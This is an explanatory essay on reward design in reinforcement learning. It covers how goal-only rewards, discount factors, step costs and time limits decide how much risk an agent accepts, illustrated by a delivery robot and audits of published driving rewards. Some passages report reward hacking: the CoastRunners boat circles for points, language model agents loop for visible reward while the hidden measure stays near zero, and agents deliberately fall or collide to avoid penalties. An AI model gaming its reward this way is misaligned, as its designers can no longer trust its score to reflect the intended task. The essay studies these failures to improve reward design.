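# Goal-only rewards and the designer's preference for safety over speed

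## What a goal-only reward says and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. A human designer usually writes the rule for assigning it. A rule that gives a reward only for reaching a goal is short and clear, but it doesn't specify how much danger the designer would accept on the way.

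A delivery robot has to bring a parcel to a door. It can cross a narrow ledge in 10 steps, with a 5% chance of a fall on the last step that would end the run, or walk round in 20 steps with no chance of a fall. It receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the door and 0 at every other step. Its designer would readily choose the long route, because saving ten steps matters little and a fall means a broken machine and perhaps an injured passer-by, but the reward includes neither of these considerations.

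### The basic terms

A state is the agent's situation at one step (here, the robot's position), and an action is something the agent can do there, such as step left. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state; "cross the ledge" and "walk round" are two policies. The return is the sum of the rewards in one run, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return (the average over many runs). Many training methods also use a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward loses about a tenth of its value over ten steps.

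Researchers call a reward sparse when it carries information only at rare moments. The main kind is the goal-only reward, which is 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 at every other step. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, call this an outcome reward and point out that, without discounting, a policy's expected return equals its probability of success.

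If the robot receives a reward of 1 for each delivery and nothing otherwise, its expected undiscounted return is 0.95 by the ledge and 1 by the long route. The undiscounted reward therefore ranks the long route first, but only because the robot fails to deliver one time in twenty by the ledge. The designer also wants to avoid breaking the robot, and the reward doesn't count that damage. Discounting favours the earlier arrival and can reverse the ranking.

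A shaping reward is an extra reward that the designer adds to the one defining the task, to speed up learning. An example is a small reward for each step towards the door. *Support2Sim* (2026), a paper on training robots in simulation, compares two rewards for the same object-moving tasks. The dense one rises as the gripper approaches the object, grasps it, lifts it and carries it over the target. The sparse one gives 1 for success at the final step and has no shaping or penalties.

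Harm during a run can be terminal failure or side damage. Terminal failure, such as the fall, ends the run before the agent reaches the goal. Side damage does not stop the agent from reaching the goal, as when the robot scrapes a parked bicycle but still delivers the parcel. Under a goal-only reward, terminal failure deprives the agent of the reward it would otherwise have earned, but side damage does not reduce its reward.

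A goal-only reward can leave a terminal failure unpenalized. In Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, a standard teaching exercise, the agent crosses a small grid of slippery ice with holes in it. The default rewards are 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for stepping on ordinary ice or falling into a hole. A run ends when the agent falls into a hole or, on the smallest map, after 100 steps. An agent that falls in on its second move therefore gets the same return as one that wanders on safe ice until time runs out.

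### Why designers pay only for the goal

The usual advice favours goal-only rewards. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) starts from the rule in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook that the reward should communicate what the designer wants achieved, not how. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) phrases it as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

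A survey of 19 publications on self-driving cars found that 13 rewarded habits of good driving as well as its results. One penalised lane changes. Avoiding lane changes is sensible on most roads, but the penalty also discourages the car from moving over to give room to a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. A reward only for arriving safely would have left the car free to change lanes when that helped.

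Experts also make mistakes when they design elaborate rewards. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experienced practitioners to train an agent in a tiny grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Of the practitioners, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended. Many had scored each situation by how good it looked, forgetting that the algorithm adds up the scores over the whole run. For example, if a hungry agent that isn't thirsty earns as much as a fed one, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger would have captured the task correctly.

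Goal-only rewards are also easier to design. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) cites a brick-stacking robot whose designers had to balance five fairly complicated cost terms. That work takes expertise in both reinforcement learning and the task, and the designers must already know what good behaviour looks like. A yes-or-no test of success requires much less knowledge. With the paper's training method, a simulated robot arm also learned better from this binary reward than from shaped ones.

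Booth and colleagues wrote that practitioners rarely used sparse rewards because agents struggle to learn from them. This has since changed in robotics, where Tsao and colleagues list several recent works that rely on the outcome reward alone. Other works add little to it. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026), a robot earns its task reward for lifting a bottle to 25 centimetres, and the researchers use the same test to evaluate it. Across all tasks, the only additions are light penalties on joint speed and abrupt changes of action. These may well make movement gentler, but neither measures damage.

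### What the omission amounts to

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the classic argument against simple objectives. In its example, a robot earns a reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over. The paper argues that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment may implicitly give no weight to the rest.

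Indifference to the vase would be harmless if the agent had no reason to touch it. But training that maximises return will favour any amount of damage the reward doesn't penalise if that damage brings "even a tiny advantage" on the task. Saving a single step is enough of an advantage when there is discounting or some other penalty on time.

Amodei and colleagues accept that adding a penalty for breaking the vase works, because the designer has thought of that harm. They worry about the many harms nobody has listed, such as a shorted socket or a damaged wall. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) makes the same point with a factory example, where rewarding an agent for making a widget may be easy but penalising all the possible side effects is hard. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, turned the problem into a box-pushing puzzle in which the agent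 can do something irreversible on its way to the goal.

I think this argument applies fully to the vase, because the return is the same whether or not the vase breaks, but only partly to the ledge.

A fall does affect the goal-only reward, because a robot that falls does not deliver. But the reward does not distinguish a fall from any other failure to arrive.

Knox and colleagues compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Any sensible group of people would prefer the parked car, yet seven of the nine published reward functions they could test gave the crash a higher score. A goal-only reward avoids that mistake, but it still scores both cars at 0, so it treats a crash as no worse than a missed trip.

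The reward weighs a fall correctly for some designers. If the robot exists only in a simulator, a fall loses one delivery and nothing more. The designer of the physical robot has a lower risk tolerance, which is the highest probability of failure that a designer would accept to save a given amount of time. This designer's tolerance for saving ten steps is below 5%, and the reward doesn't encode it.

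Adding a penalty for falling would not break the textbook rule that a reward should specify what to achieve, not how to achieve it. "Do not fall" concerns an outcome, whereas "keep off ledges" is an instruction about how to reach the door, and a bad one when the ledge is dry and the street is flooded. Knox and colleagues include collisions among the things that a reward for driving should measure, along with progress, travel time and fuel. By that standard, the goal-only reward follows the textbook rule but leaves out part of what the agent should achieve.

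### Two problems that look similar

Sparse rewards are also hard to learn from, which is their better-known drawback. An agent that never reaches the goal receives only zeros, which give it no information about how to improve. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a binary reward was enough to train a video model on mazes, where the model already succeeded fairly often, but gave little useful signal on harder puzzles where its initial success rate was close to zero.

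Researchers have made much progress on this difficulty. Koenig and Simmons, in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that a small penalty for every action, or different starting values, can make the search for a goal tractable. Andrychowicz and colleagues had their agent replay failed runs as if where it ended up had been the goal. In a test where the agent must flip a row of bits to match a target pattern, a standard algorithm solved rows of at most 13 bits without this replay method and 50 bits with it.

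Solving the exploration problem doesn't add the designer's preference for safety to the reward. Suppose the delivery robot has tried both routes thousands of times and has measured the odds of a fall exactly. Under its reward, a fall still counts the same as one missed delivery. Some shaping methods are guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged, so they can't add the preference either. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) notes this guarantee for the method it uses to speed up robot learning.

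The other related problem is reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared, so it never needed to finish the race. Although it caught fire and rammed other boats, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

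Newer agents do this too. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes language model agents that settled into a loop worth about 22 points of visible reward. Their score on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted stayed near 0, while completing laps would have earned about 50.

Unlike the boat, the delivery robot does what its reward was meant to measure. It reaches the real door, the sensor there works, and the designer would agree that every parcel it brings has arrived, so a better sensor would change nothing. Amodei and colleagues reasonably group side effects and reward hacking as cases of a wrong objective, but the two need different fixes. The boat's designers needed a measure of finishing the race, whereas the robot's designer already has a sound measure of delivery and lacks a penalty for falls or a limit on how often they may happen.

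### Where the missing information can come from

A side channel is any source of information about what the designer wants other than the task reward. The simplest kind is a label, where a person or a program marks a state or a run as dangerous. The agents in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) learn from one-bit warnings in grid worlds whose descriptions never mention safety. With comparisons, a person watches two runs and picks the better one. With demonstrations, a person steers the robot along the long route so that it can learn from the example. A stop signal is an interruption by a person who does not like where a run is heading. Self-driving cars already produce many of these, and California requires companies to report disengagements, which include every occasion when a safety driver takes over. Some of these sources reveal more about risk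 than others. A single demonstration of the long route shows which way the designer would go when the chance of a fall is 5%, but not when it is 0.1%. An agent may also still behave unsafely after learning from such sources. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of safety in robotics, concludes that training on human preferences can steer a policy away from unsafe behaviour but does not rule it out.

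## Calculating how much risk a reward accepts

A reward function and its discount factor together determine how much added risk the reward accepts for reaching the goal sooner, whether or not the designer has considered this tradeoff. For a goal-only reward, a single inequality gives that amount.

### The inequality for two routes

If the robot arrives after T steps, its return is γ^T, and if it falls, its return is 0. A route on which the robot arrives with probability p therefore has an expected return of p·γ^T, and a goal-only reward ranks the risky route above the safe one when

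p(risky) · γ^T(risky) > p(safe) · γ^T(safe)

With γ = 0.99, the short route is worth 0.95 × 0.99^10, or 0.859, and the long route is worth 0.99^20, or 0.818, so an agent that has learned the task perfectly will cross the ledge. With γ = 1, the values are 0.95 and 1, and the same agent will take the long route. The choice changes at γ ≈ 0.9949, where γ^10 = 0.95. Moving γ past that value doesn't change how dangerous the ledge is or how much a broken robot costs the designer.

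Rearranging the inequality shows that if the safe route always succeeds, the agent will take a faster route whenever that route's probability of failure is below 1 − γ^d, where d is the number of steps saved. At this limit, called the indifference point, both routes have the same expected discounted reward.

| γ | Value of short route | Value of long route | Risk accepted to save 10 steps | Risk accepted to save 100 steps |
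| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.569 | 0.358 | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.859 | 0.818 | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 0.995 | 0.904 | 0.905 | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 0.999 | 0.941 | 0.980 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row, which has no discounting, is also extreme because no saving of time justifies any extra risk. The robot would take a thousand-step detour to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a fall. Raising the reward for a delivery from 1 to 1,000 would not change the accepted risks or the ranking of the routes, since it multiplies both sides of the inequality by the same number.

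The accepted risk also depends on how long each step lasts. Suppose an engineer speeds up the controller so that the robot makes ten decisions where it used to make one. The routes now take 100 and 200 steps, and at γ = 0.99 the accepted risk of a fall rises from 9.6% to 63.4%, although the robot walks the same paths at the same speed. To keep the old behaviour, the engineer would have to raise γ to about 0.999. Readers of a research paper therefore need both the discount factor and the step duration to work out what the reward favours. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully described the discount factor, the step duration, the reward function and the conditions for ending a run.

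When the arrival time T varies, the average of γ^T replaces γ^T. This slightly favors variable arrival times over fixed ones with the same average. At γ = 0.99, a route that is equally likely to take 10 or 30 steps is worth 0.822, a little more than one that always takes 20.

### Where the discount factor comes from

Designers often choose γ for reasons unrelated to wanting the task done quickly. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, distinguish tasks that have discounting built in, such as investments affected by interest rates, from tasks where the designer adds a discount factor to make the learning method work. This added factor keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end and makes some of the estimates used in training less noisy. Sometimes the designer just uses the software's default, as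 Hao (2026) did in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, which trained a simulated robot arm to reach past obstacles with γ = 0.99.

Values of γ close to 1 tend to slow learning, but lower values can change which policy is best. Dewanto and Gallagher define the critical discount factor as the value of γ above which the best policy stays the same. This value differs from task to task. It is 0.9949 in the two-route example, and they measured it at about 0.83 in one small navigation grid. Finding it is generally hard, even for someone who knows all the probabilities and rewards.

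They also cite a result by Petrik and Scherrer. When rewards are sparse, as goal-only rewards are, going below the critical value is likely to improve learning, because the agent's estimates get better by more than its target gets worse. A designer who follows this advice moves towards the part of the table where the agent takes more risk.

An agent looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99. That is five times the length of a 20-step trip, but still too few for the robot to walk round. It does so only if the figure is above about 195, and if the chance of a fall were 1% instead of 5%, the figure would have to be about 1,000.

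A more natural reading of the discount factor comes from Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), who interpret γ in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* as the probability that a run continues from one step to the next. At γ = 0.99, something outside the agent's control has a 1% chance of stopping the robot at each step. Dewanto and Gallagher give a person shutting the robot down and an engine failing as examples. The chance of an interruption is then 9.6% over ten steps and 18.2% over twenty, and the values 0.859 and 0.818 are the probabilities of a delivery. On this reading, crossing the ledge is the better way to get the parcel to the door, because ten more steps in the street endanger the delivery more than the ledge does.

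If the robot's battery does fail that often, the designer has learned something useful, but the reward counts a flat battery the same as a fall, which does much more harm. A robot trained with γ = 0.99 also behaves as if the battery fails that often even when it never does. A fall from a ledge depends on where the agent is and what it does, and Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a constant γ may describe interruptions badly when they depend on either.

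Fedus and colleagues, building on work by the biologist Peter Sozou, explain that the formula γ^T fits a risk of interruption that is constant and known. If the agent is unsure how large the risk is, other formulas apply. One standard kind of uncertainty gives a discount of 1/(1 + kT), where k is the average risk per step. With k = 0.01, the robot accepts an 8.3% chance of a fall to arrive after 10 steps instead of 20. If both routes began with the same 100-step walk, it would accept only 4.5% when planning from the start, and would choose the long route. With γ^T, the shared walk would not change the risk the robot accepts.

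### Side damage

Suppose there is also an alley that leads to the door in ten steps, where the robot always scrapes a parked bicycle and always arrives. The alley is worth γ^10 and the long route γ^20, so the alley is worth more at every γ below 1 and the same at γ = 1. The calculation leaves out the probability of a scrape, so no value of γ makes the robot avoid scraping the bicycle.

Hao's experiment illustrates how an arm can have a good success rate and still cause side damage. The arm had to reach a target past two pillars whose thickness it could not sense. In the simulation it could pass through them, with a small penalty for each step inside. Hao trained it on pillars with a radius of 30 millimetres and tested it on thicker ones. On the thickest, with a radius of 55 millimetres, arms whose reward had no term for keeping clear of the pillars collided in about 90% of runs. The share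 of runs that reached the target stayed high, and Hao concluded that it carried no information about safety.

The reward for these arms penalized collisions, so it encouraged more caution than a goal-only reward would. But it also penalized every step and gave no credit for distance from a pillar. The arms learned to pass within about 10 millimetres of the pillar's surface, which saved time but was safe only as long as the pillars stayed thin.

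### Step costs and early endings

Many designers encourage speed with a step cost instead of a discount factor. In the simplest version, the agent receives −1 at every step until the run ends and no bonus for reaching the goal. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) recommends a reward of this kind because it is easy to write and needs no discounting. On a simulated arm, agents learned more slowly with this reward than with one for getting closer to the target, but once trained, they reached the target two to three times as fast.

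On the two routes, this reward goes badly wrong if a fall ends the run. Arriving by the ledge scores −10, as does falling off on the last step, while the long route scores −20. The ledge therefore scores higher even if a fall is certain. Falling earlier scores higher still: a robot that falls off the ledge at step 3 scores −3, which is more than it could score by delivering the parcel.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves the same point for an idealised agent that knows its environment perfectly. If all rewards are negative, this agent takes an action that leads to certain immediate death whenever one is available. If rewards are never negative, it avoids such actions. This is because death is worth the same as receiving a reward of 0 forever, which is better than a future of negative rewards and no better than a future without negative ones.

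Subtracting the same amount from every reward can turn a cautious agent into a suicidal one. According to Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, such a shift is harmless if all possible runs from a given state have the same length. Tasks that end at a goal or a failure don't usually meet this condition.

The effect can also mislead researchers who compare learning algorithms. *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of diagnostic tasks, includes a pair in which the agent can either keep moving between two states until time runs out or end the run early. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards stopping early will look good on the −1 task and bad on the +1 task, without having learned anything about either.

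Hao may have met the problem in practice. In preliminary trials where a collision ended the run, the arm without the clearance term ended up colliding in 100% of runs. Hao treated this as a failure to learn and from then on let runs continue after a collision. The published coefficients may explain the result. An arm that wanders until time runs out after 100 steps loses at least 5 in step penalties, plus a penalty for its distance from the target. A collision carries a penalty of 0.2 and, if it ends the run, prevents all further penalties. Until the arm has learned how to reach the target, it therefore loses less reward by colliding than by continuing to search.

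Vasan and colleagues avoid this trap by letting an episode end only at the goal. If the robot runs out of time, they move it to a new starting position, keep counting, and add the time that the reset takes, so the robot can't improve its return by giving up. In their example, the limit is 100 steps and each reset takes 20. A robot that reaches the limit three times and then succeeds in 25 steps gets a return of −385.

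The same rule could cover falls. If picking the robot up and returning it to the start takes 20 steps, the ledge route takes 11.6 steps on average, compared with 20 for the long route. The long route is faster only if recovery takes more than 180 steps. The rule suits a designer who cares only about average delivery time, but it still leaves out the injured passer-by.

Adding a goal bonus also removes most of the incentive to fall. With +1 for arriving and −0.01 per step, the ledge scores 0.85 and the long route 0.80, so the robot still crosses the ledge but has no reason to jump off it. A robot maximizing this reward accepts up to a 10% chance of a fall to save ten steps, almost the same as with discounting at γ = 0.99. On trips of much more than 100 steps, however, the step penalties exceed the bonus, and falling early again scores higher than arriving.

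### Time limits

A time limit can favour speed even without discounting or a step cost. If every run stops after 15 steps, the longer street route never succeeds, so the undiscounted values become 0.95 for the ledge and 0 for the street.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) built a small task around this effect in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. A car sits in a slow queue, nine places from its exit, and earns a reward of 1 only for reaching the exit. At each step, staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward, while overtaking has an 80% chance but also a 10% chance of a collision that ends the run. With unlimited time and no discounting, the car should never overtake, because it will eventually reach the exit by staying in the queue. With nine steps left and nine places to go, it has about a 0.2% chance of reaching the exit if it stays in the queue and about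 a 13% chance if it overtakes at every step. An agent that could see how much time remained learned to adapt its overtaking accordingly.

In another of their tests, a simulated one-legged robot earned reward for moving forward. It learned to hop efficiently and then to throw itself forward and fall just before time ran out. It gained some distance by falling and lost no reward, because the run was about to end anyway.

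Whether such behaviour is a mistake depends on why the limit is there. If customers reject parcels that arrive after step 15, the limit belongs to the task, and Pardo and colleagues recommend showing the agent how much time it has left. Often, though, the limit exists only to restart the simulator and give the agent varied experience. Pardo and colleagues then recommend that the learning algorithm treat a timeout as an interruption and add an estimate of the reward the agent would have collected if it had continued. This removes the delivery robot's artificial reason to hurry across the ledge.

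### Comparing a reward with human judgement

The inequality applies only to goal-only rewards. Knox and colleagues propose a more general test, which works for any reward function whose return for a whole run can be calculated or estimated.

The first step is to compare pairs of runs that almost everyone would rank the same way. The run people prefer should have the higher return. The −1-per-step reward fails this test because it gives a higher return to a fall on the last step of the ledge than to a safe delivery by the long route.

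A reward that orders single runs correctly may still accept too much risk, so the test goes on to gambles. The designer picks three runs. B is an outcome the agent can have for certain, often by doing nothing. C is what happens if a risky attempt succeeds, and A is what happens if it fails. The designer then looks for the probability of success, p, that makes the gamble exactly as good as the certain outcome. Writing G for the return of a run:

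G(B) = p · G(C) + (1 − p) · G(A)

Solving for p gives [G(B) − G(A)] / [G(C) − G(A)]. For the delivery robot at γ = 0.99, the fall is worth 0, the long route 0.818 and a successful crossing 0.904, so p is 0.904. The accepted risk is therefore 9.6%, as in the table above.

In an example from Knox's slides, a successful drive scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. These scores put the three outcomes in the right order, but a policy that succeeds in 90% of drives and crashes in the other 10% has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. The indifference point is a success probability of p = 50/60, or one crash in every six drives, and any reasonable owner would leave such a car parked.

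To compare such a number with human driving, Knox and colleagues convert it into kilometres per crash. At the indifference point, there are p/(1 − p) successful drives for each crash. Knox and colleagues assume a crash happens halfway along the route, so the distance per crash is [p/(1 − p) + 0.5] times the route length. In the example from the slides, that is five and a half routes. If the route is 10 kilometres long, any car that averages more than 55 kilometres per crash is acceptable under the reward.

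### What published driving rewards accept

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 self-driving papers, mostly from leading conferences and journals, and picked 10 to study in detail. They wrote to the researchers when information was missing, and applied the test to the nine papers for which they had enough information.

The seven rewards that scored the crash above the parked car usually did so because they rewarded progress. In a simplified case from Knox's slides, a car earns +1 for each of four stretches of road and −1 for crashing on the fifth, for a total of +3, while the parked car gets 0. One of the published rewards, by Min and colleagues (2019), gives up to 1 per step for driving fast and subtracts 10 for a collision, so ten steps at top speed are enough to offset a crash.

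The remaining two rewards rank the parked car higher, so Knox and colleagues could calculate their indifference points. One, by Isele and colleagues (2018), gives +1 for crossing an intersection, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step. Ignoring the small step cost, its indifference point is ten successful crossings per collision.

For comparison, the researchers estimated how far different groups of Americans drive between police-reported crashes. Their lowest benchmark was a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. To estimate it, they multiplied that age group's crash rate per kilometre, the highest of any age group, by 37 to account for alcohol. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would accept a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

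The benchmark is rough, but that does not come close to explaining a factor of 2,000. Police reports miss many minor collisions that a simulator would count, and one of the seven rewards that favoured the crash was for a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply. A fairer defence is that these were research projects and nobody intended to put the resulting car on a road, but the rewards still did not describe the task that the papers were about.

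The calculations also assume no discounting. Knox and colleagues argue that a task with a natural end should be specified this way, and that discounting is part of the learning method. In nearly all the papers, however, the agents were trained with discounting, so they were maximising something slightly different from what the test measured.

The effect of discounting depends on the reward. Suppose a car earns +1 for arriving after 100 steps and −10 for crashing after 50. Without discounting, the indifference point is ten successful drives per crash. With γ = 0.99 it rises to about 16.5, because the crash comes sooner than the arrival and is discounted less. Discounting therefore makes staying parked the better choice at lower crash rates. With a reward like that of Min and colleagues, the bonuses for speed come before the crash, so discounting makes the crash matter even less. Repeating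 the test with the discount factor used in training gives a better picture of what a particular agent was trained to optimize.

### The car that learns not to move

One objection to demanding human-level safety from a reward is that it would prevent a car from learning to drive. A car that has just begun to learn crashes constantly. If the reward penalizes each crash as heavily as it should, staying parked will earn more than driving at that skill level, so the car will stay parked and never improve. On this view, low crash penalties are a practical necessity.

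Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but do not think it justifies a lenient reward. A penalty light enough for a car that is still learning will be too light once the car drives well, so the designer would have to keep raising it as the car improved. They suggest writing the true reward with the risk tolerance that people want on real roads, and helping the car learn by separate means. The designer could start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small crash penalty and raise it step by step to its true value. Because the leniency is temporary, it does not change which policy is best in the end.

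This seems right in principle, since how dangerous a crash is does not depend on how far training has got. It may not work in practice, and Knox and colleagues list a demonstration as work still to be done. Hao's results offer a little support. Multiplying the collision penalty by 50 did not make the arm freeze. It still reached the target without a collision in 90.2% of runs on the original pillars, compared with 92.5% before, and its collision rate fell from 6.5% to 1.0%. But the arm was also rewarded for getting closer to the target, and a collision did not end the run. Learning to drive in traffic is much harder, and Hao warns that a very large penalty might overwhelm the signal to reach the goal.

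### Newer audits

Later reviews of driving rewards describe similar weaknesses. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that designers often set the collision penalty by hand. Under such a reward, a near miss scores the same as safe driving. The review adds that the industry's safety standards contain no definition of safety that a designer could turn into a reward. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists terms that address near misses, such as penalties for being a few seconds from an impact. It also lists a small bonus for every step without a collision, which a parked car would also earn. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) still lists undesired risk tolerance as a known problem with hand-written driving rewards.

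The reward in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) includes +25 for a successful drive, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It also rewards speed and progress, neither of which a parked car has. Even without those terms, by the indifference test, driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked as long as the chance of hitting another vehicle is below 71%. For a pedestrian or cyclist, the limit is 62.5%.

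These figures describe the reward alone, without discounting. Methods in safe reinforcement learning, the field this paper belongs to, often add a separate limit on danger. The trained car may therefore drive far more carefully than the reward alone would lead it to, but all of that care has to come from the limit.

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, including Knox (2025), turn the comparison with human judgement into a score. A person ranks pairs of outcomes, which may be gambles, and the score measures how often the reward and its discount factor give the same ranking. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement, with an adjustment for ties.

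Suppose the robot's designer makes five judgements. The long route is better than staying parked, a certain fall, or the ledge with its 5% risk, and both the ledge and staying parked are better than a certain fall. With γ = 0.99, the goal-only reward matches three of these judgements but ranks the ledge above the long route and ties staying parked with falling, so its score is 0.45. With γ = 1, it ranks the routes correctly and its score rises to 0.89. Staying parked and falling still tie because both earn zero reward.

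In a study with 11 practitioners, the score made people 41% more likely to pick a reward that led to good behaviour. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners had the harder task of tuning the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents landed on the pad 63% of the time when trained on rewards from people who saw the score, compared with 20% when trained on rewards from people who didn't. The groups had only five and six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Tuning was slow even with the score, taking an average of 44 adjustments to the weights.

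The follow-up used comparisons between single recorded landings, which cannot determine how much risk a reward should accept. In Knox's car example, changing the score for a crash from −50 to −5,000 lowers the accepted risk of a crash from 16.7% to 0.2% but does not change the order of the three drives. A person comparing single drives would therefore agree equally with both versions. To tell the versions apart, someone has to ask about a gamble, such as whether a car that crashes once in a hundred drives should be on the road.

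## Adding penalties, and why shaping rewards do not help

A designer who thinks a goal-only reward makes the agent take too much risk can add a penalty for falling. A short formula gives the right penalty for the designer's chosen risk tolerance.

### The size of the penalty

Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 for reaching the door and −c for falling. On the ledge it falls on the tenth step with probability q and otherwise arrives on that step, so the same discount applies to both outcomes. The ledge is then worth

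γ^10 · [(1 − q) − q·c] = γ^10 · [1 − q(1 + c)]

The long route is still worth γ^20. Setting the two equal and dividing by γ^10 gives q(1 + c) = 1 − γ^10. If q* is the designer's risk tolerance for saving ten steps, the penalty that puts the indifference point there is

c = (1 − γ^10)/q* − 1

At γ = 0.99, 1 − γ^10 is 0.0956. A designer who would accept a 5% chance of a fall needs c ≈ 0.91, slightly less than the reward for a delivery. A designer who would accept only a 0.1% chance needs c ≈ 94.6.

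A penalty of c divides the risk an agent accepts under the goal-only reward by 1 + c. A penalty of 1 halves that risk, and a penalty of 3 cuts it to a quarter.

The formula assumes that the robot falls on the last step. Discounting reduces the penalty less when the fall comes earlier, so a penalty of 0.87 would be enough for the 5% tolerance if the robot fell on step 5. Changing the discount factor has a larger effect. A penalty of 0.91 gives a 5% tolerance at γ = 0.99 but a 21% tolerance at γ = 0.95, so an engineer who lowers γ to speed up training has to recalculate c.

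At γ = 1 the formula gives c = −1 for every tolerance, which means the robot gets the same reward for a fall as for a delivery. Finishing sooner doesn't increase the return at this γ, so a designer who would accept some risk for speed first has to make delays reduce the return.

### Too small, too large or missing

The same penalty also determines whether the robot sets out at all. If staying put earns 0, the robot leaves only when the chance of a fall on its best route is below 1/(1 + c).

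| Penalty c | Risk accepted to save 10 steps | Risk accepted to deliver at all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.6% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 6.4% | 66.7% |
| 0.91 | 5.0% | 52.3% |
| 19 | 0.48% | 5.0% |
| 94.6 | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| 999 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

A penalty of 0.5 takes away half the value of a delivery, but the robot still crosses the ledge because that route is worth 0.837 and the street is worth 0.818. The ledge remains the best route until the penalty c passes 0.91, and then the best route switches completely to the street. A designer who tries 0.3 and then 0.5 and sees no change could easily conclude that penalties don't work.

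In the two-route example, no penalty is large enough to keep the robot at home, because the long route carries no chance of a fall. Real streets carry some risk. With a penalty above 999, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident would keep the robot at home.

Suppose roadworks close the street, leaving only the ledge. With c = 94.6 the crossing is worth −3.4, so the robot doesn't deliver. The designer may want that, but someone sending urgent medicine might accept up to a 5% chance of a fall if it would otherwise not arrive, and only 0.1% to get it there ten steps sooner. No penalty meets both requirements at γ = 0.99. The first requires c = 19, and with that penalty the second requires 1 − γ^10 = 0.02, or γ ≈ 0.998. The right γ then depends on what the designer wants, so nobody should change it just to make training easier.

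A penalty for falls can also make the robot cause a harm that the designer forgot. Suppose the alley where the robot always scrapes a parked bicycle took 16 steps instead of ten. The alley would then be worth 0.851, less than the ledge (0.859) but more than the street (0.818). Under the goal-only reward, the robot would cross the ledge and leave the bicycle alone. With a penalty of 94.6 for falls, it would avoid the ledge but take the alley, scraping the bicycle on every trip.

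### How planners price a dead end

Researchers in automated planning faced the same problem. Their agent usually knows all the probabilities in advance and looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost of reaching a goal. The classic model assumes that the agent can reach the goal from every state, so it cannot represent a fall. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) sets out three models that drop this assumption and allow dead ends, which are states from which the agent cannot reach the goal. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of states, actions and chance.

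In the first model, dead ends exist, but at least one policy is certain to reach the goal from the starting state. Any policy that might fail has an infinite expected cost, because an agent stuck in a dead end accumulates cost forever. The planner therefore chooses the policy with the lowest expected cost among those certain to succeed, so the robot walks round, however small the risk on the ledge.

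The second model allows for dead ends that no policy can be sure of avoiding, and assigns a finite penalty, D, to reaching one. In Kolobov and colleagues' example, a traveller wants to attend a concert in another city. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time but is very expensive, while an ordinary connecting flight is cheap but might arrive too late. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so a sensible traveller takes the ordinary flight.

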